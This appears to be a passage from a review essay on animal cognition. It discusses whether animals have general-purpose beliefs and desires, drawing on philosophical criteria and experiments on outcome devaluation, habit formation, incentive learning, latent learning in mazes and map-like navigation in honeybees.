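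Beck's argument would hold even if the pigeon could use quantities for many goals. It might use the same rough sense of number to choose the bigger pile of grain and to avoid the bigger group of rivals. So a state could be general-purpose in the goals it serves while recombining only in limited ways. Humans also have this rough sense of number, but they know that 10 is more than 9 because they can count. A thinker can therefore have some states that fail the constraint and others that meet it.

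### A language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed the language of thought hypothesis, which would explain why thoughts recombine. According to this hypothesis, brains contain a code with word-like symbols, which combine into sentence-like wholes by rules that don't depend on what the symbols are about. A creature with such a code could form all twelve of Ines's thoughts once it had the seven symbols. The code is not a spoken language like English, so animals could have one too.

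Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum made a new case for the hypothesis in 2023. They list six properties of a language-like code:

- It has discrete parts.
- A part keeps its identity when it changes roles, as "dog" does in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".
- Its sentences apply predicates to subjects.
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its sentences are available for many kinds of inference.
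- Its symbols can stand for abstract categories whose members look nothing alike.

They argue that these properties keep turning up in research on perception, infants, animals, social judgement and computer models of learning. They allow that a mind could also use other codes, such as images and maps.

Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, applied similar reasoning to honeybees. He argued that bees navigate systematically, and that a theory with symbols explains this better than a theory of neural networks without symbols. He took this as one reason to credit bees with a kind of language of thought.

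Recombination is weak evidence for sentence-like representations, because the parts of a map like the bee's can also be recombined, although none of them is a subject or a predicate. Some neural network researchers also hold that a network can keep track of which item fills which role without storing separate symbols. Logical operators would be better evidence, because an ordinary map has no simple way to show that the nectar is either in the meadow or in the orchard, or that it is not in the meadow. Millikan's claim that only humans have negation therefore also challenges the view that animals have a language of thought, at least in its full form.

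The evidence for the six properties also comes from different tasks and species. Evidence that an infant's visual system applies predicates to objects, and that a monkey represents an abstract relation, doesn't show that either the infant or the monkey has states with all six properties. The case is strongest where one kind of representation has several of the properties.

Even showing that an animal's representations have propositional structure would leave it partly open whether the animal has general-purpose beliefs. Quilty-Dunn argues that perceptual representations of objects already have this structure, and that they develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, an animal could have a state with a subject and a predicate but use it only to track a moving object. The structure would make other uses possible, but the animal would still need some way to put the state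 to those uses.

### Use in inference and away from a stimulus

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich treated inferential promiscuity as a mark of belief, meaning that any belief can be freely combined with any other in inference. He contrasted beliefs with states that carry information but are used by only a few processes.

Stich used grammar as one of his examples. Many linguists think that speakers unconsciously store the rules of their language. Suppose a linguist believes that no language has a certain kind of rule, but her own brain stores a rule of that kind. The stored rule contradicts her theory, but it doesn't change her mind. She uses it only to speak and understand speech, so by Stich's standard it isn't one of her beliefs.

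A mind could also take any belief as input but do very little with it. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, Carruthers describes a simple reasoning system that some animals might have. Suppose a deer's strongest desire is to drink. The system searches for a belief of the form "if I do this, I will drink" and finds one about going to the hollow. It then checks whether the deer knows how to go there and whether present conditions allow it. If they do, the deer goes. If not, the system searches for a further belief about how to get into a position to go. If it hasn't succeeded after a fixed number of such steps, it turns to the next strongest desire.

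Almost any fact could be the "if" part of such a belief, so this system doesn't limit what the deer's beliefs are about. But it uses a belief only if that belief is linked to a current desire in the right way, and it cannot even join two facts with "and". The deer could use one fact for many goals, including new ones, so its beliefs would be general-purpose for guiding action. They would fall well short of Stich's standard, however, because most of them would never affect any other belief.

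In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) holds that a thinker with concepts must be able to entertain many of the thoughts she can form by recombination even when what they are about is not present. An animal that could recognise any of four colours in any of three shapes, but could think of each combination, such as a red square, only while seeing an example, would not meet this requirement, even though it had all twelve combinations.

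Quilty-Dunn rejects this condition. He holds that a concept is a kind of representation, which a creature can have without any particular ability to use it, and he notes that it isn't clear what dependence on a stimulus is. The sight of an empty fridge may prompt Ines's thought about the shop, but she can use that thought just as well as if nothing had prompted it. Camp's condition therefore has to be about whether Ines can think of the shop when it is out of sight, not whether something prompted the thought.

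He may be right about the word "concept". But if a creature can have a state only in the presence of what it represents, it can't use that state to plan a trip or remember where water was. General-purpose beliefs therefore need to meet Camp's condition, whether or not concepts do.

### One representation, several needs

Sterelny's "decoupled" representations are free in another way, since they aren't tied to one response. His first example is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle. Depending on the circumstances, it may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert.

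Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, discusses a difficulty that Sterelny mentions in a footnote. The monkey may have three detailed representations, of an eagle about to strike, an eagle at a middle distance and an eagle far away, each tied to a single response. Its different responses would then come from differences in what it perceives. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but thinks there is a better test. He calls a representation decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motivational states. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry.

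This test is more relevant to general-purpose beliefs because it varies the goal. An animal could still pass it without having a general-purpose belief if the sight of shadow led it to rest and the sight of fruit led it to climb, with no single representation of the tree behind both. Papineau points out that frogs seem to work like this. They use different visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without disrupting the others.

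Learning complicates the test further. An animal that has learned only to make a certain movement when it hears a bell will do so whether or not it wants the result. But an animal might also learn what the movement produces. Papineau imagines a rat of this second kind that presses a lever at the bell when hungry and pulls a chain at the same bell when thirsty. Its representation of the bell would be decoupled in his sense. He argues that Sterelny must already credit rats with this kind of learning, because Sterelny relies on it to explain well-known rat experiments. Decoupled representations would then be much older than Sterelny conjectured when he wrote that they may have first appeared in great apes that kept track of one another's minds.

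The argument works against Sterelny, but training could have given the imagined rat two separate links, one for each need. To show that it has more than these links, the rat would have to use what it knows about the bell to meet a third need without retraining.

Sterelny also thinks that preferences are more advanced than drives. On his view drives help to regulate the body, while preferences can aim at changes in the outside world, don't depend on an immediate rewarding feeling, can be learned and can be ranked. He suggests that they may have arisen only in the human lineage. Papineau doubts that the line is so clear:

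- The male sex drive is as basic as any, and it already aims at something in the outside world, which is to fertilise eggs.
- An animal that often passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark, and will learn new behaviour to reach it even if no food follows.
- Human preferences may depend on feeling after all. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient, "Elliott", who had lost normal emotional reactions to imagined events, and who could spend up to half an hour on an everyday choice without making it.

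The landmark is evidence that animals can acquire new wants by simple means, but not yet that they can combine those wants with whatever else they know.

### Islands of reason

Hurley holds that an animal has reasons of its own on an island of practical rationality only if it can pursue one end by several means and use one means for several ends. A thermostat does something a little like this, so she also requires that the animal be able to make mistakes, which she thinks depends on its evolutionary history as well as its complexity. A monkey might meet both conditions when it infers that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, yet be unable to reason in the same way about which tree has the most fruit.

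The monkey is hypothetical, but Hurley also discusses a real chimpanzee called Sheba, studied by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimp got that dish and Sheba got the other. She would have got more by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. Sheba had previously learned the numerals 1 to 4, and when Boysen put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets, she immediately began pointing to the smaller number. When Boysen went back to using sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

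According to Hurley, the numerals gave Sheba a reason for acting that she didn't have when looking at sweets. A rival explanation is that she understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Boysen later tested five chimps with a dish of sweets beside a dish with a numeral. Three did as well as they had with two numerals, while the other two performed at chance. Hurley argues that if temptation were the problem, sweets should have been even harder to resist next to a mere numeral. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on three of the five chimps. If the rival explanation is right, Sheba had a rule that applied in both settings and a separate difficulty acting on it.

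### What people fail to connect

People also fail to apply what they know. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they should turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Hurley reports that 90 to 95 per cent choose only D, or D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, such as filling the tank after borrowing the van.

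Failures can last for years outside the laboratory. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this inconsistent set on different occasions.

Neither failure violates the Generality Constraint. Someone who leaves the 7 face up can still understand the thought that there is a D behind it, and Lewis could entertain the thought that the street and the railway were perpendicular. Evans required only that a thinker be able to have a thought, not that she notice what follows from it.

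The failures rule out an extreme form of Stich's standard, on which each belief must actually affect every other belief to which it is relevant. A person with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs to compare, but even checking every pair would not have exposed Lewis's contradiction. It takes three beliefs to produce, and there are about 167 billion sets of three. *Invertebrate Minds* similarly argues that no human could follow some proposed norms of rationality in a realistic amount of time. People rely on quick rules of thumb instead. So a usable version of Stich's standard must require that beliefs be available for inference, even if their owner often fails to use them.

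Hurley similarly says that people who fail Wason's test have a general ability they don't always exercise, and that what they say is evidence that they have it. That is fair, but the evidence has to be independent of the failure, or anyone could excuse any animal's failure in the same way. People who fail can usually follow an explanation of the right answer, and Lewis corrected his beliefs once he saw the problem. An animal can't explain itself, so the comparable evidence would be success as soon as an experimenter removes a distraction, as perhaps happened with Sheba when numerals replaced the sweets.

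The table below applies the standards to three cases. Suppose the insect has one memory of one route and uses it only to reach food, and the rat stops working for a reward it no longer wants. Each entry depends on the conditions stated in it.

| Standard | Insect with one route memory | Rat that adjusts to a changed reward | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sensible combination (Generality Constraint) | No | Not shown by this behaviour | Yes, for most everyday ideas |
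| Some new combinations (weak constraint) | Only if parts of the memory can enter other representations | Yes, if it can combine its ideas of the action and the reward with others | Yes |
| Availability for wide inference | No | Not shown, since one kind of inference would be enough | Yes, if unused abilities count |
| Thought about absent things | Only if it can recall the route away from the landmarks | Yes, if it represents the reward before receiving it | Yes |
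| Several responses to one representation | No, if the memory only makes it follow the route | Yes, if pressing and not pressing count as two | Yes |
| Different behaviour for different needs | No | Only if the same knowledge also serves another need | Yes |
| Reasons within one setting | No, if it cannot change its means | Yes, if it also adjusts when the action stops producing the reward | Yes |

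## Experiments that change what an animal wants

A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the food may be combining a belief about the lever with a desire for the food. Or it may have only a link from the lever to a movement, which has weakened. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have distinguished between these possibilities by changing what a rat wants without teaching it anything new about the lever. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a reward unattractive after training, then tests whether the animal still works for it when none is delivered.

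### Making a food disgusting

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, so that experimental rats learned to dislike the food they had earned and control rats learned to dislike the other food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, the experimental rats pressed less than the control rats.

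The free food rules out several other explanations. Rats in both groups had been ill and had come to dislike one of the foods, so the difference can't be due to lingering sickness or a general loss of interest in eating. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed, in later tests where the rats could earn food again, that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the lever had produced the food they came to dislike, so the rats must have kept some record of which food the lever produced.

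### Stored and computed values

A rat could learn to press a lever without keeping any such record. Suppose it stores one number for pressing, and each press moves that number a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat received. If the food is worth 1, the stored number is close to 1 after long training. Illness then changes the food's value to −1, the same change used in the simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. The rat does not press the lever while it is learning to dislike the food, so the stored number stays close to 1.

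A second rat stores how likely the lever is to give food and how good the food is, and it multiplies the two whenever it has to decide whether to press. Before the illness, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. Afterwards it is worth 1 × −1 = −1, even though the rat has not touched the lever since.

| | Rat that dislikes the earned food | Rat that dislikes the free food |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value at the start of the test | 1 | 1 |
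| Stored value after seven presses without food | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Stored value after seven presses with food | −0.04 | 1 |
| Computed value at the start of the test | −1 | 1 |

The third row shows why the lever must give no food during the test. If it did, the first rat would get something disgusting at each press, and its stored number would fall below zero by the seventh press. It would then press less than a control rat, just as the second rat does, even though it never knew what the lever produced. When no food comes, the stored number falls at the same rate in both groups, so a stored number for pressing can't explain a difference between them.

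A real rat may combine these two designs, with its behaviour depending on both a stored value and a computed value for the same lever. The rats with an aversion to the earned food still pressed a little, and Dickinson later recalled that he and Adams had suspected these remaining presses were habitual.

### Criteria for belief and desire

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if it meets two criteria. As *GOALIATH* summarises them, the belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

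In Adams and Dickinson's design, the illness changes how much the rat wants a food, so a change in lever pressing is evidence that the rat meets the desire criterion. Comparing earned food with free food helps test the belief criterion, because disliking a food should affect pressing only if the rat has learned that pressing produces that food.

An experimenter can test the belief criterion more directly by reversing what the action does. On an omission schedule, food arrives only if the animal doesn't respond. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal came before food. Once pecking cancelled the food, the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through two full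 cycles of this in 40 trials. A pigeon that understood that pecking cancelled the food would have learned to leave the signal alone, but this one started pecking again because holding back had made the signal predict food.

The paper was a reply to Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who had objected that nobody can test one belief in isolation, because an experimenter can always save a hypothesis by changing a background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this. They said that their criteria were practical aids and that an animal might fail them because the experimenter had changed the wrong thing. But they still wanted clear conditions under which scientists would stop explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, since people are tempted to see purpose even in a sunflower turning to the light. They argued that evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in natural settings, so experimenters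 can tell the two apart only in unusual ones. This is a good reason to use levers, which rats did not encounter as they evolved.

A rat can meet both criteria without having a thought like "pressing causes food". Preparing to press might call up a representation of the food, and that representation might now produce disgust, making the rat less likely to press. This process requires two associations, but no multiplication or representation of causation. One association records what follows pressing and the other depends on the food's current value, so the rat would have separate belief-like and desire-like states, even if they had much less structure than a sentence.

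### Practice and habit

Adams reported in 1982 that more training could remove the effect. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500 before making them dislike the food. In the unrewarded test, the 100-reward rats pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but the 500-reward rats pressed just as much. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, a learned response that continues whether or not the animal still wants the outcome.

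Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, tested for habits by changing the mice's desires and then by changing the facts. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same early training, some mice had two days on the final reward schedule and others had seven. Before one test, each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had worked for. Before another, it could drink the other flavour, which controlled for general fullness. In each test, the mice had ten minutes with a lever that produced nothing. Mice with two days of final training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. Mice with seven days showed no reliable difference.

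Manusky and colleagues then reversed what the lever did. A drink arrived every 20 seconds as long as a mouse left the lever alone, but each press restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. They also pressed more the next day, when no drinks came. Seven days of training had made their pressing less sensitive to what they wanted and to what the lever did.

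### Separating the two in the brain

If habits and goal-directed actions depend on different mechanisms, brain damage should be able to disrupt one without the other. In 2004, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine reported that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, still pressed less for a devalued food after training that made intact rats press out of habit. The next year, Yin and colleagues found roughly the opposite after damage to part of the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum. Those rats ignored devaluation after training that left intact rats sensitive to it. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau had found a similar pair of effects in 2003 by damaging two parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

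The opposite effects of damaging the two regions suggest that one set of circuits uses the current value of the outcome and another can produce the same lever press without using that value. Either result alone could have meant that the damage just made rats better or worse at the task in general.

Manusky and colleagues used a virus to make cells in the dorsolateral striatum respond to a drug that quietened them. Heavily trained mice given the drug again adjusted to devaluation and to the reversed lever. Extra practice had apparently left their knowledge of what the lever produced in place and only stopped it from controlling their behaviour. Permanent damage before training can't show this. A habitual mouse may therefore have a belief-like state that a devaluation test does not detect.

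### Whether the overtraining effect replicates

Extra training does not reliably produce habits, even in rats. Much seems to depend on the rule linking lever presses to rewards. On a ratio schedule, each reward takes a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an interval schedule, a press is rewarded only after some time has passed, so extra presses earn little. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats' sensitivity to devaluation seemed to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to it. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that ten days of twice-daily training also did not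 make rats' action sequences habitual.

The rate of reward may also matter. In a 2025 experiment described in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, heavily trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when rewards became available about every 90 seconds, but not when the interval was about 15 seconds. The faster schedule also gave the rats more reward overall, which could itself have caused the difference.

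Dickinson suggests that steady pressing weakens the animal's knowledge of what pressing does. An animal that presses all the time no longer sees that it gets nothing when it doesn't press, so it loses some of the evidence that its presses matter. This might explain why a choice between two actions can protect against habits, since doing one means not doing the other. His suggestion fits less well with the mice whose sensitivity returned when Manusky and colleagues quietened one brain region, because those mice had no chance to learn about the lever again.

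Behaviour may also not follow a simple path from goal-directed action to habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) found that rats were insensitive to devaluation both at the very start of training and after extensive training. At the start, the rats also chose less selectively between the trained lever and unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they had not yet learned what each lever did. In other experiments, a surprising reward or an unexpected meal before the test made rats' habitual actions goal-directed again, so habits need not be permanent.

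Results in people have been weaker. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who practised a simple task for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training, two of them using Tricomi's task. Four laboratories later ran an experiment with plans fixed in advance and found no overall effect of training either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, from 2025, reports three more experiments in which the researchers changed what a key press did. When pressing began to reduce the chance of a reward, people with three days of extra practice slowed down as much as people with less practice.

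Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers will also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the procedure doesn't make the outcome unattractive enough. For example, someone who still quite likes crisps after eating a bowl of them has a good reason to keep pressing a key for more.

### Devaluation in insects

Insects can also stop responding to a signal for something they no longer want. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then smelled an odour followed by a drop of water. Four pairings made them prefer the odour. When the experimenters let the crickets drink their fill, the preference disappeared. Control experiments showed that the crickets could still smell and move normally and were still motivated to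 explore odours.

After four pairings a day for three days, the crickets preferred the odour even when they were full of water. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have the full effect, so the spacing of the training mattered as well as the amount. Mizunami noted that nobody had reported another animal losing sensitivity in this way with more training in this kind of learning. Gonzalez and de Brugada (2026), in *Habits in Pavlovian learning*, have since reported that taste preferences can also resist devaluation after extensive exposure.

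The crickets had learned that an odour predicted water, which is Pavlovian learning, but not that any action of theirs produced it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether crickets meet Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. A simple circuit could also explain the result. In Mizunami's model, the odour has to activate both a response pathway and a group of cells that release the chemical octopamine, and being full of water keeps those cells inactive. Extra training strengthens the response pathway until it works without them. As predicted, a drug that blocks octopamine abolished the preference after standard training but not after extended training. This mechanism is much like the hunger signal that Millikan imagined in the older rat pup, and it doesn't require a state that represents water separately from what to do about it.

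Honeybees provide better evidence. In an experiment Mizunami describes, bees learned that an odour predicted sugar, and the experimenters then paired the sugar with bitter quinine. The bees responded less to the odour afterwards. Quinine changes the bees' reaction to sugar specifically, so a general fall in hunger does not explain this result.

Researchers sometimes use "habit" differently for insects. In *Habit formation circuit in Drosophila Melanogaster*, Kjartansson, Subay and colleagues (2026) describe fruit flies that learned about an outside signal when training was short, but about their own behaviour when training was twice as long. The researchers call the second result habit formation, but a fly can learn about its own behaviour and still be sensitive to the value of the outcome. Testing for that sensitivity would require a separate devaluation experiment.

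### Tasting food in a new state

Illness changes a rat's desire for a food by giving the rat a bad experience with it. Hunger and thirst change desires less directly, although they seem easier to use.

Heyes and Dickinson describe experiments from the late 1980s in which Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained rats while hungry and tested them while thirsty. The thirsty rats worked harder for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they had already had a chance to consume both while thirsty. Without that experience, they acted as if they did not know that sugar water was better for a thirsty animal.

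Balleine and Dickinson found that changes in hunger work the same way. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. They called the missing step incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good an outcome is in a bodily state by consuming it in that state. Manusky and colleagues filled mice up on chocolate drink, which provides this experience automatically because the mice are still drinking as they become full.

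In the numerical example, a computing rat multiplies the chance of food by the food's value. Incentive learning means that hunger does not set that value directly. Suppose a rat has learned to value pellets at 1 by eating them while hungry. When it is full, eating a pellet would be worth only 0.2 to it, but it keeps computing 1 × 1 until it eats one while full and corrects the value. Until then, it has a correct belief about the lever but an out-of-date desire for pellets.

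Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses experiments on incentive learning to argue that desires and basic drives affect action in different ways. A rat's pressing for pellets does not fall as soon as its hunger does, as it should if hunger were the desire that makes it press. Instead, hunger affects how the rat experiences food, and that experience changes how much the rat wants it. Hunger is therefore one of the causes of the desire for pellets, and one can change without the other. Butlin considers this sharp distinction between drives and desires an advantage of his account over Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire.

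Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, holds that hunger is a desire to eat that doesn't derive from any other desire. He argues that it feels like such a desire and is well suited to keeping the body supplied with energy. Someone with his view could say that thirsty rats want to drink but don't yet know that sugar water helps. Tasting it would then correct a belief and leave the desire unchanged.

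This reply is harder to make for the rats that were full. On Matthen's view they no longer had a desire to eat, but they still pressed the lever for food. He could say that they kept pressing because of another desire for pellets, formed while they were hungry. But then, as Butlin claims, the state that combined with their knowledge of the lever was not hunger. Hunger might still be a desire in some wider sense, since it makes us eat what is in front of us, but it is a poor candidate for the state that selects actions through practical inference.

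### A salt cue that changes sides

Salt is an exception to the pattern of incentive learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a particular metal lever appeared, they would get intensely salty water in their mouths, whatever they did. The rats learned to back away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it, though they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

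The rats had probably never been short of salt before. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, laboratory animals almost never lack sodium because their ordinary food contains plenty, so experimenters can create a need that is new to them. If the rats had stored only a bad value for the lever, the lever should still have repelled them. They must have kept some record that the lever predicted salt, and their new need changed how they reacted to that record.

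The psychologist Frederick Toates had proposed in the 1980s that a learned cue becomes more or less attractive depending on the state of the body. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he based this on how the taste of food changes with the body's state, since even seawater tastes good to an animal that lacks sodium. On this view, the lever's attractiveness depends on how good the salt would taste to the animal now.

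The salt experiment and the hunger experiments may have tested different processes. Robinson and Berridge's rats did not have to do anything to get the salt, so their approach shows that a cue attracted them, not that they chose an action for its result, and they met no version of the belief criterion. But this may not fully explain the difference. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, sodium shortage also increases responses associated with salt in rats that have had no chance to relearn its value. If so, rats need incentive learning for some rewards and not for others. Salt has a distinctive taste and some of the rats' ancestors must have run short of it, so evolution could have given rats a way to revalue that taste without experience.

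The rat had learned that the lever signaled salt, and this was useful for a need it had never had. Its training had not linked the two. But the rat probably inherited the connection between needing sodium and seeking salt and only had to fit a new cue into it, which limits what the result shows about generality.

### From changed values to new goals

Most devaluation experiments show only that an animal gives up a goal. Dickinson and Dawson's rats also used old knowledge to pursue a new one. While hungry, they learned what their actions produced, and they used that knowledge when they were thirsty. They had to taste the rewards again while thirsty, but they did not have to relearn how to get them. Similarly, Ines might use the closing time to return an umbrella when she has only ever used it to buy milk.

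The rats' desires changed less than Ines's, though. Ines wants a different result when she returns the umbrella, while the thirsty rats wanted the same two things they had wanted when hungry, but in different amounts. Each rat may have kept a lasting record of what an action produced and changed only the value it attached to the product. That is enough for a rat to use one fact to meet two bodily needs. The result doesn't show that a rat could use its knowledge of the lever when it didn't want to consume the food, for example to keep another rat busy.

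In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made the test more specific by giving rats two actions, each with its own reward. When they devalued one reward, the rats mainly reduced the action that had produced it, whereas a general drop in motivation would have reduced both. Such selective changes in desire also affect behaviour outside lever-pressing experiments. Eurasian jays, for example, search for the food they have not just eaten. But Colwill and Rescorla's rats had practised each action with its own reward many times. They already knew which action produced the devalued reward, so they did not have to combine two facts that they had learned separately.

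## Studies of knowledge gained before it has a use

Millikan thinks animals learn only through practice that is rewarded. One of her arguments is that experimenters always reward the animals they study. An experimenter can test her view by letting an animal explore without a reward and checking later whether it learned anything useful. Psychologists were already doing this with rats in the 1920s.

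### A maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known version in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 junctions, each with one path leading on and one leading to a dead end. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group never found food and kept making many errors. A third group first found food on day 11, and its errors dropped sharply the next day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, from then on this group performed as well as the rats that had found food every day.

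Tolman argued against stimulus-response psychologists, who held that experience strengthens connections between what an animal perceives and what it does. On this view, the food on day 11 could strengthen only the turns that the rats had just made, including many wrong ones. Rats fed from the start had needed many meals before they made few errors, but the late-fed rats needed only one. Tolman concluded that the late-fed rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until they were fed. Psychologists call this latent learning.

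One reply is that exploring is itself rewarding, so the rats without food were rewarded too. There is good evidence that some animals like to explore. In 1950, Harry Harlow and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle without a food reward. But a rat that likes exploring would find a dead end as rewarding as a correct turn. A liking for exploration could therefore explain why the rats learned something in the first ten days, but not why they began avoiding dead ends on day 12.

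The stimulus-response psychologist Clark Hull later developed a theory that could explain the sudden change. In this theory, an animal's tendency to respond depends on the strength of a learned link multiplied by the incentive on offer. Suppose that after ten days a rat's link to the correct turn has a strength of 0.6 and its link to the dead end has a strength of 0.5, perhaps because the correct turn is always the last one it makes before moving on. With a weak incentive of 0.1, the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.05, and the rat chooses mostly by chance. If food raises the incentive to 1, the tendencies become 0.6 and 0.5. The gap is now ten times as large, so the rat usually makes the correct turn, although it has learned nothing new about the junction and has no map.

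Tolman described a harder case for this theory in 1948. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt had let rats run through a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and their only reward was returning to a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt then made some of them hungry and others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats tended to go to the food arm and the thirsty rats to the water arm. A general rise in incentive would have strengthened both links equally, so the rats must have learned which arm led to food and which led to water.

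This resembles the test in which Ines uses the closing time for a new errand, because the rats used what they had learned to meet a need they didn't have when they learned it. But in several similar experiments, rats that were thirsty during training did not learn where the food was. A strong need may narrow what a rat notices. If so, rats would learn facts they have no immediate use for mainly when they have no urgent need.

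### Bees carried off course

Tolman called what his rats had learned a cognitive map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a 2024 review, reports that most researchers now call something a cognitive map only if it represents several locations on one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. A simpler animal could rely on a chain of landmarks. *The Map's Design*, from 2025, describes a hypothetical squirrel that finds an apple tree by going from a brick house to a tin shed to a fence. If the squirrel leaves the tree by a new route, it can't use the chain to get back.

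The more places an animal knows, the more a map adds to remembering only the direction home from each. An animal that knows its home and nine other places can make nine journeys if it remembers only those directions. With a map of all ten places, it could travel from any one to any other, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 journeys. Many of these would have had no use when the animal learned the places, so maps are a good thing to study when looking for knowledge gained in advance.

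Honeybees are the most disputed case. In 1986, James Gould reported that bees carried in a dark box to an unfamiliar release point flew directly to their usual food source if there was a prominent landmark nearby. Carruthers notes in *On Being Simple Minded* that other scientists could not replicate this. They usually found that a bee caught on its way to a goal flew in the direction that would have been right if nobody had moved it.

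Early researchers could only watch such bees until they disappeared from view. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*, followed whole flights by fitting bees with tiny transponders that radar could detect. They caught some bees leaving the hive and others leaving a feeder, and released them somewhere unexpected. Each bee first flew the course it had been on when caught, or the one it had learned from another bee's dance. It then flew slowly, often changing direction, as if trying to get its bearings. Finally it flew fast and straight, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. These last flights began on all sides of the hive, too far away for the bee to see its goal. Menzel and colleagues inferred a map-like memory because the bees could set a course from any point in familiar territory and choose between at least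 two goals.

### The clock test

A bee might manage this without a map. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network that navigates using separate memories of individual landmarks. On this kind of theory, a lost bee recognises two landmarks, recalls the direction home from each, and flies in the average of the two directions. A bee that remembers home as north of one tree and east of another would head north-east.

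In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014), Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues tested this theory by disrupting bees' sense of time. Bees read such directions from the sun, and because the sun moves, they must allow for the time of day. A bee whose internal clock is wrong should misread every direction it has stored this way. Cheeseman and colleagues trained bees to visit a feeder in a flat grass field in Germany and caught them as they left it. They anaesthetised some bees for six hours, which delays their internal clocks, and kept the others in a similar dark container. They then released all the bees at a site where nothing on the skyline stood out.

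The bees with normal clocks set off in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. The clock-shifted bees set off about 62 degrees to the right of that direction. If these bees had only stored directions to rely on, they should have kept making errors of this size. A bee that starts 400 metres from the hive and flies 400 metres at 62 degrees off course ends up about 410 metres from the hive, slightly farther away than it started.

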